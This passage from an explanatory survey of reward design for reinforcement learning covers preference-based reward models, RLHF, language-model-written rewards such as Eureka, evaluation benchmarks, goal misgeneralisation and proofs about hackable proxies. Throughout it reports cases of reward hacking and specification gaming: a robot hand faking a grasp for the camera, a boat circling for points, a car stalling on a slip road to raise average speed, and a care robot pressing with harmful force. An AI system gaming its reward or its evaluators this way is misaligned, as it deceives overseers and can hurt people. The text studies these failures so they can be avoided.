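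Seo and colleagues' list of reward terms has the advantage of being simpler than these designs, and it has worked on two different real robots. It is less suitable when the manner of walking itself matters, because each further detail needs another term and another weight. Recordings of human movement reduce that work. *T-GMP* (2026) rewards a humanoid for resembling human movement in general, and reports that its results depend much less on the exact weights of the other rewards.

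## Learning the score from judgements or having a model write it

Peng and colleagues had to add a reward term for each detail they wanted in their robot's gait, and some movements are very hard to describe this way. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could say how many points each degree of rotation or centimetre of height should earn. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing such a reward for a simulated one-legged robot. They multiplied its speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with its height, the power of its motors and its backward speed. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flips of a robot whose trainer, instead of writing a reward, watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip.

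### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain how such choices become a reward:

1. The policy, which acts at random to begin with, practises in a simulator.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discard the pair.
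3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for each step, so that the totals for the clips agree with the person's choices.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The policy's new behaviour provides new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the chance that a person prefers the first is

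$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

For predicted returns of 3 and 2, this gives $20.1/(20.1+7.4)$, or 73 per cent. The result depends only on the difference, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73 per cent. Equal returns give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict how often the stronger one wins.

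Training reduces $-\log P$ for the choice the person made. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if she picked the second. Picking the second clip is more surprising, so it changes the network more, raising that clip's predicted return relative to the first. One choice doesn't show which moment of a clip was good. But the network predicts a reward from what happens at each step, so over hundreds of pairs it can learn which moments tend to appear in the preferred clips.

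People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. This lowers the 73 per cent to 71 and caps predictions at 95 per cent, so a single mistake can't force an extreme change in the rewards.

To save the person's time, they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and mostly asked about pairs on which the three disagreed. They call this a crude method, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

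The researchers asked judges for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people gave more consistent answers that way. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from numerical scores, even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### The backflip experiment and what followed

The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Another simulated robot learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a program learned from about 1,300 to drive level with the other cars in a racing game instead of overtaking them. The researchers made the comparisons themselves in these three experiments.

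The researchers also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to training on the real reward. People's answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those from a program that knew the reward, except on a four-legged robot, where people's answers were more useful. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, and this helped more than the hand-written reward bonus for standing upright.

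Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but in *Q\*bert* the program trained on people's answers never got past the first level. In the racing game *Enduro*, people preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the program learned more from those preferences than from the game's score. Each task had only one run with human answers, so the exact ranking of the methods isn't reliable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours and cost only $36 at the American minimum wage, against $25 for the computing.

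*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of expert play. Without using the games' scores, the system beat plain imitation in seven of nine games and was strictly superhuman in two. OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared two summaries, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model trained on the reward model's scores. The researchers hired a few contractors instead of using online crowd workers to get more reliable answers. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and companies later used it to train chatbots.

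Chess has little need of it, because the rules already score the result exactly and most people are poor judges of a chess position.

### Objections to learned rewards

People can only judge what they see. OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Christiano and colleagues had to remove the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because people can't see torque on video. A real walking robot may need that penalty to protect its motors, in which case the designer can measure torque with a sensor and add a hand-written term to the learned reward, though this only helps with problems the designer has thought of.

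Short clips also leave out later consequences. A two-second clip of a robot walking towards a staircase can look fine even if the robot then falls down the stairs. Longer clips show more but take longer to judge, and Christiano and colleagues found that they yielded less information per frame.

The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong about how people choose. It implies, for example, that if people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, they must prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. People's choices may not be that regular, and different people may want different things. People may also judge where a clip is heading instead of what happens in it. Someone who prefers the clip in which a car is about to overtake is judging the prospect of future reward, which is closer to a value than to a reward.

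A designer can test for part of this by holding back some comparisons and checking how well the reward model predicts them. Christiano and colleagues held back over a third of the answers for each model and used them to limit overfitting. Moderate errors in the predicted percentages may do little harm if the model still ranks good behaviour above bad. Systematic errors are worse, because collecting more answers of the same kind won't correct them.

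The most serious difficulty is that training changes the behaviour the reward model has to score. The model learns from clips of an early, clumsy policy. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no clip has shown, where the model's predictions may be badly wrong, and training pushes the policy towards the situations that the model scores too highly. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the tennis-like game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

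Their remedy was to keep asking about new clips throughout training, much as Singh and his co-workers kept retraining their success classifier on the policy's latest images. This works well in a simulator. But the policy has to do the wrong thing before anyone can object to it, which is unacceptable if the policy doses insulin. Ibarz and colleagues also report policies that exploited their learned rewards.

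### Preferences over imagined outcomes

A designer can instead ask people about behaviour that hasn't happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) used a learned model of the environment to generate realistic imaginary sequences of events. The model could learn from random movements or from safe demonstrations by experts. Some sequences explored unsafe states, and others were chosen for their novelty. The user rated the sequences, and the researchers deployed a policy only after the reward model had learned to predict rewards and recognise unsafe states (DeepMind, 2019).

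*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does without the environment model as well. Its method has one stage for deciding what to measure and another for deciding how much each quantity matters.

In the first stage, a language model plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. It lists aims that people might have, drops those that the available data can't measure, and turns each of the rest into a feature computed by a short Python function. For pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the rules and the hospital capacity. The model also guesses how low and how high each feature's total could be in one episode.

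The second stage finds the weights. An imagined outcome is a list of totals drawn at random from those ranges. The software presents two of these lists, which differ in at most two features so that they are easy to compare, and records which one is preferred.

The invented robot from earlier was scored by the distance in metres minus $a$ times the energy in kilojoules, and the difficulty was choosing $a$. If the designer prefers 10 metres for 2 kJ to 4 metres for 1.25 kJ, then $10 - 2a$ must exceed $4 - 1.25a$, so $a$ is below 8. If she also prefers 5 metres for 1 kJ to 10 metres for 2 kJ, $a$ is above 5. These two answers narrow the range to between 5 and 8 without the robot having to move. The next question should compare two outcomes whose ranking depends on where $a$ lies in that range.

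This version assumes that every answer is correct. A single mistake could rule out the correct weight, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a version based on Bradley–Terry. In that version, they train several models and ask about the pairs on which the models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated domains: setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a group of automated cars on a motorway. Each domain had two "true" rewards, which the method had to recover without seeing them. For each learned reward, they calculated how closely its ranking of 500 simulated episodes matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

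### When a detailed description is not enough

Instead of only listing the features, a language model can write the whole reward from a description of the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this approach under favourable conditions. They showed the true reward's code to one language model, which described it in words, and a second model then wrote a reward from that description. The descriptions included how to weigh one outcome against another. In one description, for lockdowns, an extra 1 per cent of the population in a critical condition counted as being as bad as the strictest level of rules.

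The second column below gives results for writing the reward directly. For the third column, a language model read the same description but used it only to answer questions about imagined outcomes.

| True reward | Written from the description | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdown: illness, strictness, stability | 0.58 | 0.71 |
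| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The remaining case was a lockdown reward with an extra penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low. Learning this reward from comparisons reached only 0.32, and having a model write it directly did worse.

Direct writing worked perfectly when the goal was a single average. It did badly on the first insulin reward, where the result was 0.21 with the detailed description and 0.16 with none, a difference well within the variation between runs. Part of the problem was that the description mentioned a non-linear measure of risk without giving its formula. But the first lockdown description did give the exchange rates, and the language model still wrote a poor reward. With a less specific description, of the kind a careful person might write, comparisons raised the first insulin result from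 0.27 to 0.85, but did worse than direct writing on the traffic reward for speed and safe distances.

When the true reward supplied the answers instead, 2,000 noisy comparisons gave 0.73 and 0.94 for lockdowns and 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin. These figures may somewhat overstate performance. The true rewards apply to real sequences of events, so the researchers had to translate them into preferences over imagined totals, and they fitted that translation to the same episodes they used for the final test.

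The first stage was essential. When the researchers skipped it and drew imagined outcomes from the raw observations, the insulin results fell to 0.44 and 0.07. The raw data have 96 variables for insulin and 312 for lockdowns, and many of the questions were about variables unrelated to the goal.

None of these experiments used human answers, so it is still unknown whether people can choose sensibly between imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared rankings without training policies on the learned rewards. Training pushes a policy towards extreme behaviour, and a reward that ranks ordinary episodes well could still score unusual ones too highly. The method also depends on the list of features. If nobody thinks of scuffed walls in the first stage, no question in the second will cover them.

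### Having a language model write and revise the reward

A language model's first attempt at a reward matters less if the designer can test it and ask for another. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this loop. The paper cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were not the best possible.

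Eureka gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each. Eureka then scores the policies with a separate measure, such as the share of attempts that succeed, and keeps the reward that produced the best one. GPT-4 receives that reward's code and a record of how the value of each term changed during training, then writes 16 new versions. Each run lasts five rounds and trains up to 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues did five runs for each task.

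In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a given orientation. A revised reward had the form

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{orientation}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{closeness}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{spin}},$$

with terms for the correct orientation, for keeping a fingertip near the object, and against spinning it too fast. GPT-4 had made the first term more sensitive, put a limit on the second and added the third. The record of individual terms helps with such revisions because a term that stays flat throughout training probably isn't teaching the policy anything. Without this record, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

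Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed experts' rewards on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen through many turns after it had practised rotating the pen to random orientations. Many of Eureka's rewards were quite unlike the experts', and a few that worked much better were negatively correlated with them.

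The comparison favours Eureka in one respect, because the loop selected rewards using the same measure that decided the final result, but the experts had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit their own rewards. The results are good evidence that rewards that work well in training can be found by automatically searching through many candidates, the part of reward design that people find especially tedious.

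Later systems mostly change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges earlier attempts in a tree so that the search can return to a promising one. *R²E* (2026) gives language models specialised roles and keeps a shared pool of the best rewards. *RF-Agent* also acknowledges that such methods are slow and use a lot of compute, because each round requires more policy training.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tries to reduce this burden by treating a bad reward as a bug. When a language model writes a reward in a single attempt, two faults are common: the agent can collect small bonuses without finishing the task, or the code misreads the information the simulator provides. After a short trial run, the system runs simple checks for such faults and the language model revises the code, up to three times. In a grid world where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success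 rose from 2.3 per cent without added rewards to 97.6 per cent.

The control experiments make this result less impressive. Warning the language model about the common faults in advance produced much of the improvement. When the first attempt and the revisions both used the same detailed instructions, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising. Writing four rewards and keeping the best was also competitive.

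### The measure that the loop still needs

Every version of the loop has to decide which policy is better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this point to a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who distinguished the reward that a system learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. The best reward is then

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big],$$

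where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$, and $F$ is the evaluation measure. The language model searches for $R$, but somebody has to supply $F$.

This is still useful, because $F$ can be much simpler than $R$. It doesn't have to guide early learning, so a sparse measure such as "reached the far wall" will do. The loop can choose the intermediate rewards, but it can't correct a wrong $F$. If the evaluation measure were the earlier score with an energy weight of 6, under which diving scored best, the loop would search for the reward that best taught the robot to dive.

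*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target, but threw it under Eureka's reward. The success measure counted only where the package ended up, so the loop did not favour pushing over throwing.

They replaced the success rate with scores from a model that can interpret video. The model breaks the instruction into steps, watches the trained robot, scores each step from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. Across four tasks, the resulting rewards made the humanoid follow its instructions more closely than Eureka's did, with about the same success rate. However, another AI model rated how well the humanoid followed instructions, so an error common to both models could go unnoticed.

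Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, argue that a good evaluation measure may be no easier to write than the reward itself. They wanted a driver that wins races in a realistic video game while following the rules of motorsport, and "good sportsmanship" has no obvious formula. Their system has an AI model compare every pair of newly trained drivers, using video and driving data, and ranks the drivers from these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model. To save training time, it discards new rewards that conflict with earlier preferences. A person comments on the best driver before the next round. The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level program with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

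In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) asked for particular gaits, which are easier to recognise than to write down. A robot dog told to trot, for example, might earn a high reward for moving forwards while dragging its hind legs. Their system keeps a record of every reward function, the behaviour it produced and a video model's criticisms. On three difficult gaits, removing the record of earlier attempts cut the average accuracy from 51 to 11 per cent, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2 per cent. A policy trained with the full system also made a real robot dog trot.

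But three other video models gave the trot produced by a rival method an average of 3.94 out of 5, even though that policy had scored zero on a measure combining staying up, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. People preferred the movements of the Sadikoglu system in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the gait, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports high-scoring policies that human raters found unnatural.

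A rule for checking rewards can fail for the same reason as an evaluation measure. One rule in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* raises an alarm if a policy earns a high reward but rarely succeeds. Running tasks have no moment of success, so the rule raised false alarms on them and led the language model to change rewards that didn't have that fault.

People can also provide the judgement directly. In one of the Eureka experiments, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change. Of 20 other people, most preferred the resulting gait to the one Eureka had found by itself, even though the new gait was slightly slower and would have scored lower on a measure based only on speed.

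The Gran Turismo researchers object that human feedback takes too much effort when a search produces many candidates, but the number of judgements need not be large. Finding the best of 16 policies takes 15 comparisons if the answers are consistent, so five rounds would take 75, far fewer than the 900 for the backflip. The waiting may be a bigger problem. Fully training a Gran Turismo driver takes about ten days, and the shortened training in each round takes a fifth of that, so somebody would have to return about every two days to judge the next set of drivers.

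## Checking whether the behaviour is what was wanted

After training, the designer still has to decide whether the policy does the intended job. In tracking, she can judge this from the same error that drives the controller, but a high return shows only that the policy did well on the reward formula. If the formula omits something she wanted, the return doesn't measure it, however many trials she averages.

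A policy may behave wrongly because the reward gives its highest score to the wrong behaviour. It can also fail under a correct reward, if it learned something other than the intended behaviour that happened to earn the same reward during training.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The circling bicycle is one of many examples of specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case from a game, in which a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the race track. The game's points were a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. Collecting points may usually go together with racing well, but the boat could collect them without racing well.

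Skalse and colleagues also mention the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that many researchers use to compare learning algorithms. Its reward is usually forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. In 2021, Zhang and co-workers reported a half-cheetah that had learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the designer wanted a running gait or speed by any means, but the return is the same in either case.

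### Goals that matched only in training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that fail even though the reward is correct. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a policy still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward there, because it appears to optimise something other than the reward it was trained on.

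In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward for the coin was what the designers wanted. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so more practice on those levels could not have distinguished between them.

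A success rate can hide this failure unless it is compared with a baseline. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often a player picks up the coin just by passing it, collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

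The remedy is to vary the training conditions, since rewriting the reward would not help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Such a small change isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner instead of the cheese until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

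Sometimes the designer hasn't decided what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

A robot that always practised walking to a door straight ahead might have learned only to walk straight ahead. In a new room, walking steadily to the wrong place would be harder to spot than falling over, and could do more damage because the robot would still have all its skills.

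### Before training: ranking sample behaviours

A designer can catch some faulty rewards without training anything. She collects sample behaviours, asks the stakeholder (the person whose aims the system should serve) to rank them, and compares that order with the order of their returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

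$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ counts the pairs of behaviours that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ counts those they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only for the person. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

In their example, a car receives a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a driver who completes nine trips in ten safely and crashes on the other, for an average return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward ranks this driver above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

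The three invented gaits show how this could help with weights. Suppose the designer prefers walking to standing, and standing to a dive that ends in a fall.

| Energy weight $a$, fall penalty $b$ | Order by score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | walk, dive, stand | 0.33 |
| $a=6$, $b=1$ | dive, walk, stand | −0.33 |
| $a=8$, $b=5$ | stand, dive, walk | −0.33 |
| $a=1$, $b=5$ | walk, stand, dive | 1 |

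The negative values would have exposed two bad formulas before the robot took a step. The first formula ranks walking highest, but its coefficient is only 0.33 because it ranks a dive above standing still. That ordering could matter early in training, when the robot can't walk yet.

Adding a potential-based reward, which is a harmless kind of hint, does not change the coefficient if the behaviours in each pair start from the same range of states and the task has no end. Under those conditions, the check does not wrongly flag the added reward as a problem.

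Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants looked at a ranking of 12 sample runs and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65 per cent of the time when they had only the reward functions and the ranking, 93 per cent when they also had the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they had a chart of the rankings as well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how demanding the work was at 1.96 with the coefficient and 3.19 without it.

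The improvement is large, but the ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which stood in for an expert. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking, but it did not test how well a real stakeholder would supply one. Participants also took about half as long on average with the coefficient, though the difference was not statistically significant and the times excluded producing the ranking.

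*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. The preferences were human judgements from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. With five or six people in each group, both averages are very uncertain. Because the coefficient saved little work (participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without), the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of it directly.

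The check's reliability depends on which runs are sampled. In Hungry Thirsty, where the agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid, 12 varied runs gave nearly the same result as 1,200. A humanoid with 29 joints can misbehave in many more ways, and training may produce one that nobody thought to include in the sample.

### What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described how they designed rewards for self-driving cars worked this way.

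In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the results of this habit with 30 people who had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry Thirsty task. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as possible. 83 per cent of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent passed when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore written a reward that failed to describe a very simple task, and many could have missed the mistake by testing only an easy layout.

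The main cause was that participants rated each situation by itself. One gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both, reasoning that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. Each number seems reasonable, but a learner adds them up, so an agent that stays at the water can collect up to $200 \times 0.3 = 60$ points in an episode without eating. The best policy under this reward was to keep drinking. While designing their rewards, 83 per cent of the participants rated situations in this way, but only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

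Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit their rewards, adjusting them to suit one algorithm in ways that made them worse for others. They trained new agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, the agent trained on the discarded reward was fed for about 28 of the 200 steps in an average training episode, compared with about 0.2 steps for the agent trained on the submitted reward.

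A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards each time by how well the agents did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, on the same scale as the alignment coefficient, so they were almost unrelated. An agent's behaviour after training, whether good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward is right. The experiments cover only one small grid world, but training on the finished reward again with a second algorithm is an easy precaution wherever training is fast.

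### After training: other measures and other conditions

Designers should evaluate the trained policy on a measure that was not used to train it. For the walking robot, this could be the share of crossings without a fall, along with the largest force on any joint. Designers should also not use the measure to choose among policies, because keeping the best of 80 policies on a measure optimises that measure too.

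She should also watch the robot's trials, including some picked at random and the ones with the worst results, and then change the conditions by moving the door, the starting place or the furniture. Researchers found the CoinRun failure by moving the coin.

It isn't obvious which changes will reveal the most. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program searched for driving scenes that would help a designer correct a reward. Some useful scenes looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The scenes the program chose led to better rewards than scenes chosen at random or by apparent difficulty, although the designer in these tests was simulated.

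### A benchmark with human raters

The most detailed comparison of scores and human judgement comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026 for reward-writing systems like Eureka. It ran six published methods on simulated robots, using the same learning algorithm for every method on a given task. Five of the methods trained 40 policies in each search, and the sixth trained four.

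A method called REvolve, which lets several groups of rewards evolve side by side, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another. The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time and measured the effect over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of the process;
- keeping the version of the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward;
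- summarising the feedback to the language model;
- judging candidate rewards by task success.

Many of the other choices, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. But adding a few simple choices to an existing method produced the two highest-ranked methods in the study.

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips without knowing which method produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The table shows how strongly their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the scores gave the same order.

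| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies, such as the half-cheetah | 0.57 |
| Robot arm caring for a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

Of 67 humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, which is the one supplied with the task. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and the illustrated examples flail. To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the problem was the reference reward.

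A care robot tasked with scratching a patient's itch did well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences.

The two cases need different checks, because a viewer can see a humanoid flailing, but measuring force or torque requires a sensor. Having an AI model watch the clips doesn't remove this problem. In the benchmark, the AI judge was about as accurate as the human raters on low-scoring policies. On high-scoring ones, its completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

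The human study was small, with 300 usable ratings from two raters, both authors who knew its purpose. Only 24 clips were rated by both for completion and 17 for naturalness. On these clips, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, and were identical in 42 and 53 per cent of cases. The result for the humanoids is firmer than these figures suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale and the raters had high confidence in every one. They were much less sure what natural movement would look like for the robot arms.

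### When a proxy is safe to optimise

These failures raise the question of whether a designer could choose a proxy that no learner can game. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

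They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal cannot happen. To gain a point on the proxy, the robot has to clean one more of those two rooms, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, which is worth the same.

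This safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. The owner values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.5, but the proxy gives the first 0 and the second 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for all environments with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result still holds if only policies close to the best are considered. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down.

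The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves policies that no learner would find. The researchers themselves call the definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and co-workers. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. This is closer to what a designer can test. If the robot already has a walking controller that people trust, a newly trained policy should at least match it on falls, forces and arrivals.

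Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a safe setting, then validating that policy before deployment. They doubt that anyone can safely treat such a reward as the full definition of what people want.

### Stronger learners

Even if a policy passes these checks, a stronger learner trained on the same reward can produce one that fails them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and an Atari game, trained policies on them, and evaluated the policies with the true rewards. They varied the learner's strength mainly through the size of its neural networks, which ranged over a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, stronger learners did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the decline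 was abrupt.

In one traffic simulation, the aim was to keep the average journey short, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let an automated car join the motorway, which slightly slowed the others, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose that nine cars travel at 30 metres per second, and that all ten would travel at 25 if another car joined. If that car stops on the slip road instead, the average speed is $9 \times 30 / 10 = 27$, so the reward is higher even though the car never finishes its journey.

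Pan and colleagues warn that extending the visible trend would not have predicted such a change. The proxy and the true reward were also strongly correlated in most of their cases, so a good ranking of sample behaviours gives only limited reassurance.

A stronger learner can also improve the behaviour. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew more skilfully and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level. Similarly, the simulated humanoid that threw itself at its target learned to walk there when it had a deeper network. Since a stronger learner can make the behaviour better or worse, the designer has to repeat the checks whenever the network, the training time or the sensors change.

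### Agents built on language models

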